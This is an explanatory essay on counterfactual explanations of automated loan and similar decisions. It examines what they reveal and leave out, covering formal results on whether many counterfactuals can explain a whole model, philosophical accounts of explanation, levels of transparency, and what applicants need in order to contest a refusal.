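# When counterfactual explanations are not enough: explaining how an automated system works as a whole

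## What does a counterfactual explanation tell you, and what does it leave out?

A counterfactual explanation is a statement that a decision would have been different if certain inputs had taken certain other values. It is one of several methods for explaining the decisions that computer models now make, or help to make, about loans, university places and job interviews. Most people affected by these decisions could not follow the model's arithmetic, and they do not need to follow it to understand a counterfactual. They learn of a change in their circumstances that would have turned a refusal into an acceptance, but not how the model calculated the result.

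Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) popularised counterfactual explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. In their standard example, a lender tells a refused applicant that her annual income was £30,000 and that she would have got the loan with £45,000. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, trace the approach back to a 2014 paper by Martens and Provost on sorting documents, which explained a document's label by finding a set of words whose removal would change it. Later writers usually cite the 2017 version, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell were fairly open about its limits.

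### Scores, thresholds and boundaries

A bank might decide on loans using a model that takes a list of numbers describing an applicant, such as age, income and account balance, and outputs a score, perhaps an estimate of the probability that the person will repay. The decision depends on whether the score is below a threshold set by the bank or at least equal to it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) denotes the model by a function $f$, the applicant by a point $x_0$ and the threshold by $t$. The decision boundary is the surface in the space of inputs at which the decision changes. With only two inputs, say income and age, one could draw it as a line with refusals on one side and approvals on the other. The line may be straight, or it may curve and enclose separate areas of refusal among the approvals.

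Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out that companies often compute the score by combining an estimated probability with costs and benefits before they apply the threshold, so a bank may lend to a rather risky applicant if the interest rate is high enough. A refused applicant wants an explanation of the final decision. A counterfactual gives her the point closest to her own on the other side of the decision boundary.

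### The 2017 definition and how to compute it

The formal definition closely follows the loan example: a system returned score $p$ because the variables $V$ had the values $v_1, v_2, \ldots$; if the values had been $v_1', v_2', \ldots$ instead, with every other variable unchanged, the system would have returned $p'$. Wachter and colleagues borrow the idea of the closest possible world from philosophy. Here, it means the smallest change that produces the outcome the person wants.

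Finding that world is an optimisation problem. To train a model, engineers hold the data fixed and search for the weights $w$ that give the smallest error. To find a counterfactual for a person $x$, one holds the weights fixed and searches for a new input $x'$:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here $y'$ is the score the person wants, so the first term penalises missing the target, and $d(x,x')$ penalises distance from the person's real data. In practice, one solves for $x'$, raises the weight $\lambda$, and repeats until the score is close enough to the target. Because the search can settle on a poor solution, the three authors ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result. The other results can serve as alternative counterfactuals for the same person.

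Everything then depends on what counts as far. They proposed adding up the changes in all the variables, each divided by how much that variable ordinarily varies:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

$\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between people's values for variable $k$ and the median value. If incomes vary widely in the data, a given change in income counts for less. Adding up absolute rather than squared changes also favours counterfactuals that alter only one or two variables, so a layperson can understand them.

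A small experiment in the same paper shows how much the choice of distance measure matters. A neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their entrance exam score. For each of five students, a search then looked for the smallest change to these inputs that would make the prediction exactly average. With plain squared distance, and race held to its two permitted values, the search returned a grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another, because grade averages span a short range and changing them added little to the distance. With the MAD-weighted distance, the grade averages did not change. The first student's counterfactual became an exam score of 34.0 instead of 39.0. For the two black students, it was a higher exam score together with being white.

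The network and the students were the same in both runs. A counterfactual therefore depends partly on the distance measure chosen by whoever computes it. The authors offered theirs only as a first choice, for others to refine for each task. They also advised giving people several different counterfactuals, since the nearest one may require a change the person cannot make.

### The case for leaving the box closed

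Wachter and colleagues set out three aims for an explanation, based on what the affected person might want to do: to help her understand why the system decided as it did, to give her grounds for contesting the decision, and to show her what to change to get a better result under the current model. A refused borrower who learns that her income settled the matter can check whether the bank had the right figure and judge whether to reapply after a pay rise. Reapplying on this basis requires the model to stay the same, so Wachter and colleagues suggested that a company might freeze the model for the person concerned, or promise by contract to honour the counterfactual for a set period.

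None of these aims, they argued, requires anyone to disclose the model's internal logic. Part of their case was that counterfactuals are easier to read. Human working memory holds about seven items, while even the small law-school network had 941 weights, and other neural networks of the day could have more than ten million parameters. They also distrusted simplified approximations of the model. In an appendix they drew a curve for a score that depends on a single variable and fitted straight lines to it over narrower and wider ranges. None of the lines gave a usable estimate of where the score would fall to −10, and one gave a point where the true score was 91.5. The counterfactual for the same question was correct. A counterfactual that someone has checked against the model has the advantage of being a true statement about that model, though only about one further point.

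They also expected counterfactuals to protect trade secrets and privacy, because the company reveals only a few dependencies and no data about other customers. For trade secrets, this depended on a limit to how many counterfactuals a company must provide. Later work has weakened both arguments. *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* describes how adversaries might use counterfactuals to train a copy of a model, and Babaei and Wang (2026), in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, used counterfactuals to mount successful privacy attacks on the training data.

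Counterfactuals are also easier for a company to produce. It can compute them automatically, with the same optimisers that trained the model, without having to work out how to explain a neural network to a layperson. The authors warned that a legal duty to convey the internal logic in lay terms might rule out many standard methods. On their reading, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation contains no such duty.

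### What the authors conceded

In their conclusion, Wachter and colleagues called counterfactuals a minimal form of explanation. Counterfactuals "may be insufficient in themselves" when it is important to understand how a system functions or the rationale of a decision. They also do not provide the statistical evidence needed to assess fairness or racial bias. Wachter and colleagues wrote that people should keep pursuing more general forms of explanation for these purposes.

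Their own experiment supports the remark about bias. The network gave black students lower scores because of their race, and the counterfactuals for those students revealed this by changing their race. The counterfactuals for white students didn't change race, so anyone who saw only those would have had no sign that it played a part. Under the paper's distance measures, a counterfactual that changes a person's race shows that their treatment depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged doesn't show whether it did.

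The other part of the concession rests on the difference between a system's functionality and the reasons for a specific decision, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had distinguished in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. Functionality covers the general logic of the system, such as its criteria, decision trees and foreseeable consequences. The reasons for a specific decision cover the rationale and circumstances of one case, such as how heavily each feature weighed. A credit-scoring company can describe functionality to a customer before she applies, including which kinds of data count and what lenders will do with the score. It can usually give the reasons for her particular score only afterwards, unless the model is so simple and so fully public that she could work them out in advance.

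System functionality is how a system behaves over its whole range of inputs, and the procedure by which it does so. Rationale is harder to define, and the 2017 paper on counterfactuals uses the word loosely. The body of the paper says that counterfactuals explain "some of the rationale" of a decision, but the conclusion lists rationale among the things they may fail to deliver. These statements can both be true if the first is about which facts made a difference and the second is about why those facts should make a difference. The second sense is more useful. In that sense, rationale means the considerations on which a decision or a decision rule rests, as distinct from the inputs that would change the decision.

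A counterfactual explanation can be true without justifying the belief or decision it explains. A footnote in Wachter and colleagues illustrates this, perhaps unintentionally. Someone might believe that a person is trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn. It is true that they would not believe this if the person had another star sign, but that does not justify the belief. Fernández-Loría and colleagues stress a related point, that a counterfactual identifies what drives the system and need not reflect any causal relationship in the world outside it.

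The rule-based expert systems of early AI had the same gap. A program could justify recommending a tax cut by citing high inflation and a high trade deficit, but users had to ask the people who wrote the rule why a tax cut should depend on those conditions. When a model has learned its rule from data, there may be no author to ask.

### Local and global explanation

A counterfactual for one applicant is a local explanation, which concerns one output or a model's behaviour near one input. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs or a class of them. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives "Why did my loan get rejected?" as its example of a local question. Its global example is the standard equations for the spread of an epidemic, which let anyone work out what would happen at any given infection and recovery rates.

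*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey, reports that customers and physicians mostly need local explanations, while scientists and business decision-makers tend to favour global ones. It adds that local evidence, as it accumulates, can give some insight into global tendencies. Relying on it for this is risky, however. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), who had proposed counterfactuals two years earlier, judged that most methods then available would at best give explanations of a model's functionality that were reliable locally but misleading globally. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) observes that research on counterfactuals has focused largely on local explanations.

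Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that a model may be explainable as a whole even if individual decisions made with it are not.

### Three rules behind one explanation

Suppose an applicant lives in a region called North and earns £30,000. The bank refuses her a loan and tells her it would have approved the loan if she earned £45,000. Here are three rules the bank might be using.

Rule A approves every income of £45,000 or more. Rule B approves incomes from £45,000 to £50,000 and incomes of £80,000 or more. Rule C approves incomes of £45,000 or more in the North region and £60,000 or more in the South, the only other region.

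All three produce the same counterfactual for this applicant. Under each of them £45,000 is the lowest income at which she gets the loan, and moving to South would not help her, so no sensible choice of distance will separate them. They part company elsewhere:

| Applicant | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, £30,000 | refused | refused | refused |
| North, £45,000 | approved | approved | approved |
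| North, £55,000 | approved | refused | approved |
| South, £48,000 | approved | approved | refused |
| South, £85,000 | approved | approved | approved |

The applicant will probably assume that the bank uses Rule A. Günther and colleagues describe assumptions that people make when they read such a letter, but that a counterfactual doesn't guarantee. Their applicant is 32, has 4,000 dollars in her account, and learns that 14,000 would have been enough. She plans to save for two years, assuming that having more than 14,000 would do no harm and that the advice will still hold when she is 34. She may also assume that people much like her would get much the same advice.

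Under Rule B the first assumption fails. If our applicant finds a job at £55,000, she earns too much, and the bank turns her down again. No bank would write such a rule on purpose, but a model that learns from data may contain one. Günther and colleagues show a random forest, a common type of model built from many decision trees, in which a person who follows the counterfactual and then works even more hours loses the favourable result. They grant that a bank may be unlikely to use such an odd model, but argue that the applicant cannot tell from the explanation whether it does. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this point for models about which the recipient knows little in advance.

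Rule C breaks the other two assumptions. If she moves to South before reaching £48,000, the advice no longer holds. A colleague in South on the same £30,000 also faces a different threshold, which she has no reason to suspect because her counterfactual doesn't include region. His might, since depending on the distance measure, his nearest approval could be £45,000 and an address in North. The law-school result showed the same pattern, with race in place of region.

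To learn about system functionality, such as which of the three rules the bank uses, the applicant needs a global explanation, or at least much more than one local explanation. Even then, she may not know the rationale for the rule. If the bank published Rule C in full, she could predict its decision for any income in either region, but she would still not know why people in South must earn £15,000 more. She couldn't tell from the rule whether the bank had found that they default more often at the same income, or whether someone had set the figure years ago for reasons nobody now remembers.

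## Could enough counterfactuals add up to an explanation of the system?

The applicant in North has one letter, and it fits Rules A, B and C equally well. She could ask friends to show her theirs, a consumer group could collect thousands, and a regulator could demand a counterfactual for every customer the bank has turned down. If each letter reveals a little about the rule, enough letters should reveal all of it.

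In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (revised November 2026), Günther and colleagues prove that counterfactuals often fail to add up to an explanation of the system. Unless the recipients already know that the model is fairly simple, no finite number of ordinary counterfactuals lets them rule out anything about how it treats other people that they couldn't rule out from the decisions alone. How much this result matters depends on what counts as ruling something out.

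### What an explanation rules out

The definition starts from what the recipient knows beforehand. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of all functions that, for all she knows, the bank might be using. If she knows only that the bank uses a decision tree, $\mathcal F$ contains every decision tree. The bank's real function $f$ is somewhere among them. When she learns the result for her own data $x_0$, she can discard every function that would have given her a different one. This leaves

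$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F : g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}.$$

The explanation then lets her discard every function for which it would be false:

$$\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}} : \text{the explanation is also valid for } g\}.$$

Rules A, B and C are all still in the second set.

Günther and colleagues call an explanation non-trivial if it rules out any of the functions the system might be using, but they consider this too low a bar for a useful explanation. Their example is the gradient, the slope of the score at a person's data point. A decision tree's score is flat except where it jumps, so the slope is almost always zero. Someone who learns that her slope is zero can rule out the trees that jump exactly at her data point. But for each of these trees there is another, with the jump moved slightly, that treats every other person in a given sample the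 same way, so she has learned nothing she could use.

Their stricter test therefore looks at predictions. Draw a group $S$ of $n$ people at random and write down the scores that a function would give them. An explanation is informative if there is some chance of drawing a group for whom a certain list of scores was possible before the explanation and is impossible after it:

$$\Pr_{S}\bigl(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0,$$

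where $|_S$ restricts each function to its scores on that group. An explanation that merely repeats the applicant's own score is perfectly true of the model, and it fails this test.

To pass the test, a method still only has to exclude one pattern of scores in one small region. Failing is therefore a serious flaw, and a method that passes may be of little help.

### What a single counterfactual rules out

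A search for the smallest change can miss it, so Günther and colleagues call any point that gets the other decision a weak counterfactual. A strong counterfactual also comes with a guarantee that no nearer point gets that decision.

Weak counterfactuals are uninformative if $\mathcal F$ contains decision trees of any depth, all continuous functions, or all differentiable ones. For any finite set of points, each of these classes contains a function that passes through them. So for any function $g$ that agrees with the applicant's own result, and almost any random group of people, the class contains a function that matches $g$ for everyone in the group, gives the applicant her actual result, and gives the opposite decision at the counterfactual point. Because that function is consistent with the letter, $g$'s predictions for the group remain possible.

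The applicant might wonder whether the bank approves people in North on £55,000, £60,000 and £85,000. The bank could be approving any combination of the three, and the letter doesn't narrow the possibilities.

If the applicant knows that the model is simple, however, the counterfactual in her letter can rule out some patterns of decisions that were possible before. A tree of depth $K$ applies at most $K$ yes-or-no tests in a row, so it can sort people into at most $2^K$ final groups, called leaves. The proof lines people up so that their decisions alternate between refusal and approval, which forces the tree to give each of them a separate leaf. A tree can produce at most $2^K$ alternating decisions, including the applicant's own. The counterfactual adds one more alternation, which needs a leaf that the tree doesn't have.

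Suppose the bank had told our applicant that its model applies a single yes-or-no test. Her letter shows that someone in North is refused on £30,000 and approved on £45,000, so the test must be about income, with a cut-off somewhere in between. Everyone above £45,000 therefore gets the loan. Rule B has three cut-offs and Rule C uses the region, so neither can be the bank's rule. With this one extra fact about the model, the same letter supports the conclusion she would probably have drawn anyway.

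A limit on how fast the score can change also helps. A function is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if moving one unit of distance never changes the score by more than $L$. If the bank's threshold is zero and it reports the counterfactual's score $f(x_C)$ as well as the point itself, then everyone within $|f(x_C)|/L$ of that point must get the same decision. For example, if the score there is 0.2 and can change by at most 0.1 for each £1,000 of income, all incomes within £2,000 of the counterfactual get the same decision. But a counterfactual chosen for closeness usually lies almost on the decision boundary, where the score is near zero, so the guaranteed region is tiny.

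Strong counterfactuals pass the test for all the flexible classes, with no limit on complexity. If £45,000 is provably the nearest approval, the bank refuses everyone nearer to the applicant than that, including everyone in North between £15,000 and £45,000. This excludes a great many functions, but not Rule B, because the guarantee covers only the region around her present position, where everyone is refused. She wants to know what lies on the other side of the boundary, where a strong counterfactual gives her only one point.

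A common compromise is to search along one feature at a time and report the smallest single change that alters the decision. Günther and colleagues show that these explanations are also uninformative for flexible classes of models. The search checks only a few lines through the space of inputs, and a random group of people will almost surely include nobody whose inputs lie exactly on those lines.

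### From one letter to thousands

The result for weak counterfactuals also holds for any finite number of them. The comparison is now between someone who knows the decisions for $m$ people and someone who also has a counterfactual for each. The same proof idea works because a function that can pass through any finite set of points can pass through the $m$ people, their $m$ counterfactuals and the random group at once. Günther and colleagues extend their negative results for several other popular kinds of local explanation in the same way. They expect this to surprise people, because practitioners sometimes average many local explanations to get a picture of the whole model.

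Suppose the bank uses Rule B, and the consumer group finds a man in North who earns £60,000 and was refused. His refusal alone rules out Rule A. His counterfactual, an income of £50,000, gives the group the decision at one more point. With a thousand such letters, the group would know the decision at two thousand points. A rule could still fit all of these points and refuse applicants in a narrow band of incomes that contains none of them.

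### How far the result reaches

The theorem covers data in tables, the kind lenders use, and Günther and colleagues leave text and language models for later work. It also assumes that people's data vary continuously, so nobody in a random group will match the counterfactual exactly. But real incomes come in whole pounds, and many features are yes-or-no answers, so another applicant could have exactly the values in the letter. Her decision could then be read from the letter, which would make it informative by the strict definition. It would add very little information, though, because it covers only people who match on every feature.

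More seriously, the theorem covers only what can be known for certain. If someone wrote down Rule A in advance, checked it against the bank's decisions on 1,000 randomly chosen applicants and found it right every time, they could be 95% confident that it is wrong for fewer than about 3 applicants in 1,000. The theorem doesn't rule out this kind of reasoning, which the paper lists as a subject for future work. But the evidence would come from the bank's decisions. The counterfactuals are not a random sample, because an algorithm picked them for being close to particular applicants. A rule that is right for 997 applicants in 1,000 may also be wrong for the one who plans to move from £30,000 to £55,000.

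Experiments on copying models show the same difference between certainty and average agreement. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) compared copies trained on counterfactuals using other researchers' methods. The copies agreed better with the original model when the counterfactuals came from a heuristic search than when they were provably the closest. Khouna and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the heuristic points, which don't all lie beside the decision boundary. Weak counterfactuals, which rule out nothing with certainty, can therefore produce a better approximation than strong ones.

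The assumption that the function might be almost anything is harder to judge. Banks do not choose their models from the set of all continuous functions, and their engineers know a good deal about how smooth or how deep a model is, but the theorem concerns what the recipient knows. A simple model doesn't make a bank's letters more informative unless the bank also tells recipients that the model is simple, as Günther and colleagues recommend. A complex model is a problem even when the bank is honest, since the proof doesn't depend on anyone choosing misleading explanations, and clearer wording can't supply the information missing from the letter.

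Günther and colleagues go too far when they write that counterfactuals are never strong in practice, because all implementations rely on heuristic search. For models that combine many decision trees, Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, had already given a method that finds provably closest counterfactuals within seconds, even for large datasets. Banks could use it if their models are of this kind. The letter would then have to state the guarantee, because the recipient can't tell a strong counterfactual from a weak one by looking at it.

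### Closest counterfactuals and rules of a known form

This leaves the most favourable case, in which every counterfactual is provably the closest and the recipient knows what form the rule takes. Mansouri, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples*, worked out how many counterfactuals it then takes to identify the rule exactly. In their model, a learner picks any input she likes and receives the decision together with a closest input that gets the opposite decision. She knows how the system measures distance, so she can also discard any rule that would have produced a nearer counterfactual. The worst-case numbers vary enormously:

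| Known form of the rule | Counterfactuals needed |
|---|---|
| One cut-off on one number | 1 |
| A permitted range for each of several numbers | 2 |
| Certain yes-or-no features must all be "yes" | 1 |
| An odd number of certain features, out of $m$, must be "yes" | $m-1$ or $m$ |
| A list of if-then tests on $m$ yes-or-no features, whose outcomes switch at most twice down the list | at least $2^{m-2}-1$ |

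If the system applies a single cut-off, the nearest input on the other side is the cut-off itself, so one counterfactual reveals the whole rule. If the system instead has a permitted range for each feature, the learner asks about the input with every feature at its lowest possible value, then about the input with every feature at its highest. The two counterfactuals she gets back are opposite corners of the permitted region, which together give the limits of every range.

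A loan example shows why the kind of rule in the last row is so hard to identify, even though it looks simple. A bank asks each applicant twenty yes-or-no questions. It approves everyone who has a guarantor. Of the rest, it refuses everyone with an unpaid debt. Of those who remain, it approves only people with one particular combination of answers to the other eighteen questions. The bank can correctly tell every applicant it refuses that a guarantor would have been enough. That is a single change, so no counterfactual could be closer. A learner who knows everything about this rule except the special combination will get letters that are true and optimal, but nearly all of them will give the same advice. Each query can eliminate only one combination, so in the worst case she needs 262,143 queries, about a quarter of the number of possible applicants.

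Khouna and colleagues give a more hopeful result for decision trees and models that combine them. If each counterfactual is provably the closest one, a finite number of questions is always enough to recover the model's whole behaviour without error. In the worst case, the number of questions grows with the product of the number of cut-offs on each feature, so a model with many features can still require a great many. Unlike any customer, their questioner can also name a region of inputs and ask for the closest counterfactual within it. If there is none, she learns that the model gives everyone in that region the same decision.

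That last kind of answer is a small general explanation, since it covers a whole region. So is the guarantee attached to a strong counterfactual, which covers everyone nearer to the applicant than the counterfactual is. Prior knowledge that a model has one cut-off, a limited depth, or a score that changes slowly is general too. In all these results, the recipient learns about people who don't appear in any letter only because someone has supplied a general statement along with the instances.

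### What-if questions and the equations that answer them

Philosophers of science came to a similar view of explanation well before anyone computed counterfactuals for a loan model. James Woodward holds that an explanation traces a pattern of counterfactual dependence. Woodward (1997) adds that explanatory relationships must in principle support interventions and stay stable when various other things change. According to Woodward (2000), a generalisation can explain without being a law of nature if it relates changes in one thing to changes in another and still holds when someone intervenes to make such a change.

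In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* (2003), Hitchcock and Woodward describe the form of such an explanation. It gives the actual values of some variables, $X_1=x_1,\ldots,X_n=x_n$, and a generalisation $Y=g(X_1,\ldots,X_n)$ from which the outcome follows. In one of their examples, a plant's height might depend on water $X_1$ and fertiliser $X_2$ by the equation $Y=a_1X_1+a_2X_2+U$, where $U$ stands for unknown sources of error. The equation explains the plant's height, if only in a shallow way, because we can use it to work out how tall the plant would have been with other amounts of water or fertiliser, even though it is nothing like a law of nature.

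An intervention, in this sense, changes one variable so that any effect on the outcome comes through that variable alone. This takes a careful experiment with plants, but it is easy with a computer model, since one can change the income in the input, leave everything else alone and run the model again. Each counterfactual explanation reports the result of one such intervention but leaves out $g$.

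Hitchcock and Woodward also consider a formula that is correct only at scattered points. Galileo's law of free fall relates the height $h$ of a drop to the time $t$ it takes, by $h=at^2$. They replace it with

$$h+(h-h_0)(h-h_1)\cdots(h-h_n)=at^2.$$

The long product is zero at each of the heights $h_0,\ldots,h_n$, so the formula agrees with Galileo there, but it is wrong at almost every other height. They conclude that the formula explains nothing, even for a drop from $h_0$, and compare it to a broken watch that is right twice a day. Günther and colleagues base their proof on a similar construction, a function that behaves correctly at every point checked and arbitrarily elsewhere.

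Their remedy is to require the generalisation to hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values. For a loan decision, that neighbourhood must extend past the decision boundary, because the decision does not change for values close to the applicant's. "In North, incomes from £45,000 to £50,000 get the loan and lower ones do not" would qualify under Rule B. Hitchcock and Woodward hold that explanations become deeper as they hold over a wider range, above all when they turn a background condition into a variable. Newton's laws are deeper than Galileo's because they include the planet's mass and radius, which Galileo's law treats as fixed. Similarly, Rule C is deeper than "£45,000 gets you the loan", which assumes that the applicant lives in North.

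White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, apply Woodward's account to machine learning. They point out that Wachter and colleagues modelled their definition on Robert Nozick's theory of when a person knows something, but gave no argument that a condition on knowledge would also serve as a form of explanation. They argue that a satisfactory explanation needs both the counterfactual instances and a causal equation that supports them. The equation needn't describe how the world works, because its causes are the inputs and its effect is the model's prediction.

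White and d'Avila Garcez illustrate what a counterfactual leaves out with the example of Mr Jones, who earns $32,000 and learns that $35,000 would have got him a loan. His salary might have no effect on the decision until it reaches exactly $35,000, or $34,000 might be enough if he also enrolled on an MBA. The counterfactual doesn't show how the score varies with salary, how much salary matters compared with other features, or whether it interacts with them. They remark that physicists would not accept a list of such instances in place of the governing equation.

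Their own method, CLEAR, is meant to supply both parts. It generates artificial people similar to the real person, runs the model on them, and fits an equation to the results, giving special weight to the counterfactuals it found. It then reports the equation's fidelity, meaning how closely it agrees with the model. In one example, a neural network gave a person a 0.26 probability of earning over $50,000. When CLEAR changed the person's status to married, the network's probability rose to 0.57, while the equation predicted 0.61, an error of 0.04.

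White and d'Avila Garcez acknowledge the objection that an accurate equation may contain logistic functions and interaction terms that a bank customer can't follow. They answer that a data scientist can have the full equation and the customer a simpler extract. A customer who gets only the extract again relies on a partial account, but somebody else can check it against the equation.

CLEAR's equation is also a local explanation, with errors measured at particular points, and they do not discuss the difficulty this creates. If the model is flexible enough, small errors at those points don't guarantee small errors between them. An equation is the right kind of explanation for Mr Jones's further questions, but he also needs to know how far it holds, and someone has to establish that separately.

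### The rule, the code and the run

An equation that relates inputs to predictions still does not describe the program that produces those predictions. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules for turning an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it actually ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the data.

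The bank could provide functional transparency by printing Rule B on a card. Its programmers could have written Rule B as a few comparisons or as a large table with a row for every income, and only someone with structural transparency would know which. Suppose the bank refuses a woman in North who earns £47,000 because its computer read her salary from last year in an old file. Neither the card nor the code would reveal this error, so she would need run transparency to find it.

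Creel argues that having one kind of transparency does not guarantee having either of the others, and draws some examples from astronomy. Researchers implemented the same cosmological model in two software packages and, by comparing the results, found coding errors unknown to their field. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of telescopes carried by balloons, which corrupts the data from one flight but leaves the algorithm and the code unchanged.

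Creel also considers whether someone could understand a program by following individual cases through it. Someone who can trace every step from one input to its output understands that path, but the path may be trivial, such as one where the input immediately produces an error message, and others may be far more complicated. Tracing every path would be better, but the number of possible inputs is unlimited. To know that they had covered every path, they would need a map of the program's parts and how they interact. Creel considers knowledge of those relations a more complete form of understanding, which knowing all the individual paths cannot replace.

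This objection is stronger than the one about counterfactuals, because a traced path includes every step between input and output, which a counterfactual leaves out. Even full traces may not be enough to explain a neural network. One can follow the responses of thousands of artificial neurons to a single picture without learning why the network classified it correctly or how much each neuron contributed. Researchers now try to find this out by intervening on the network's internal states.

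Creel sees more value in local explanations than Günther and colleagues do. One of her examples is LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a complex model's behaviour near one input. For a patient diagnosed with flu, it might list sneezing, a headache and the absence of fatigue. Creel counts this as partial functional transparency, because it shows the doctor which features mattered for this diagnosis. By the same standard, a counterfactual also provides a little functional transparency. Günther and colleagues treat LIME as a variant of gradient explanations, which they prove uninformative when the model may be arbitrarily complex. This is compatible with Creel's view, because their result concerns what the doctor may conclude about the next patient and her claim is about the current one.

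### What the word "every" adds

Suppose the bank published this rule: "We approve every applicant who earns £45,000 or more." Our applicant could use it to answer her question about the job at £55,000, her colleague could use it to answer the one about South, and people who haven't applied yet could use it to answer theirs. No list of counterfactuals would be enough by itself, because people couldn't tell from the list whether anything important was missing.

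A single refused applicant on £55,000 would prove the sentence false, and anyone who found one could hold the bank to account for publishing it. A thousand true counterfactuals don't expose the bank to that risk, because they are compatible with whatever it decides about the next person. A bank may prefer to send counterfactuals for this reason, and also because it can check each one by running the model once. Checking a claim about every applicant requires a proof, a very simple model or a great deal of testing.

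A general explanation can be useful without covering the whole system. A bank that can't summarise its model in a sentence may still be able to establish something about part of it and add that to the letter. Günther and colleagues suggest, for example, including information about how stable the model's decisions are. Our applicant could decide about the new job if the bank assured her that, for someone in her position, no income above £45,000 leads to a refusal. She wouldn't need to know how the bank treats people in South or how its programmers wrote the code.

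## When does contesting a decision take more than a counterfactual?

So far the applicant in North has accepted her refusal and asked how to get a loan next time. If she instead thinks the bank was wrong to refuse her, she needs something that will make it look at her case again. Knowing that £45,000 would have been enough may not help her do that.

### Accepting a decision or disputing it

Recourse is the set of steps a person can take to get a better decision in future. Contestability is a person's ability to show that someone should review or reverse a past decision. Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactuals would help with both. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) and *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) conclude that counterfactuals help much less with contesting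 decisions than with recourse.

Someone who wants recourse assumes the decision was right and expects the bank to give her honest advice. She still depends on the bank's future behaviour, because if many applicants follow the advice and the bank then refits its model, the decision boundary may move and the advice may stop working, as König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) point out in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*. Someone who contests a decision suspects that it rests on an error, and the bank may prefer that she doesn't find it.

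The two aims also call for different counterfactuals. Recourse needs features that a person can change, such as savings, while complaints often concern features that she can't, such as race or age. If a bank's software searches only for changes that applicants could make, it won't produce the counterfactuals about race or age that might reveal discrimination.

### Two ways for a refusal to be wrong

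Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the decision-maker's own principles. For example, a bank wants to lend to people who will repay. Let $y=1$ if an applicant would repay and $y=0$ if she would not. The normatively correct decision is to approve her exactly when $y=1$. "Normatively" does not imply moral approval here, since the principle could be bad.

Nobody can observe $y$ when she applies, so the bank accepts some risk. It sets a threshold $\tau$ for the probability of repayment given her features, $p(x)=\mathbb P(Y=1\mid X=x)$. The epistemically correct decision is to approve her if $p(x)>\tau$. The bank doesn't know $p$ either, so it applies a model $\hat p$ to its record $\tilde x$ of her features and approves her if $\hat p(\tilde x)>\tau$. The record may contain mistakes.

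Suppose the threshold is 80%. Of all the people with our applicant's features, 85% repay, but the model estimates 76%, so the bank refuses her. The refusal is epistemically incorrect, but it is still normatively correct if she would have lost her job and defaulted. Only 60% of people with another applicant's features repay, so refusing him is epistemically correct even if he would have repaid.

Freiesleben and colleagues add two weaker kinds of error, which concern people similar to the applicant:

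| Level | What has gone wrong | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | The bank refused someone who would have repaid | Relevant facts that the model ignored |
| Epistemic | Her true features warranted approval | Wrong data, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestable | The model decides wrongly for her or someone close to her | A counterfactual that clashes with a sound intuition |
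| Somewhere inaccurate | The estimated probability is wrong for her or someone close to her | A local trend that runs the wrong way |

If her data are correct, an epistemic error implies both of the errors below it in the table. A normative error can occur without an epistemic one, as the man in the 60% group shows. The normative error comes first because it gives the bank the best reason to change its decision.

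### What a surprising counterfactual can prove

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on the German Credit dataset, which holds 1,000 loan records. The tree refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Most people would find this absurd, because the applications are almost identical and the larger loan should be riskier.

The example shows that such clashes can happen, but not how common they are. It was the closest counterfactual for any refused applicant, and the tree had no depth limit. The tree was right for 68% of the test cases, while approving everyone would have been right for about 70%.

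Even so, the refused applicant can't conclude that she should have got the loan. If the two applications are so alike that they deserve the same decision, and the tree treated them differently, then exactly one of its decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues construct a case where the approval is wrong. Each person has a score $x$ equal to their true probability of repayment, and the bank wants to approve everyone above 0.5. Its model estimates the probability as $2x$ for people below 0.5 and $2-2x$ for the rest, so it approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. It refuses someone at 0.20 and approves someone at 0.26, when it should have refused both.

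The same difficulty affects other local explanations. In LIME's linear approximation, a higher income might lower an applicant's score. If income should raise it, the model's probabilities are wrong somewhere nearby, but every decision in the neighbourhood may still be right. For someone at 0.60 in the same example, the model's estimate falls as $x$ rises, yet the model correctly approves everyone close to her.

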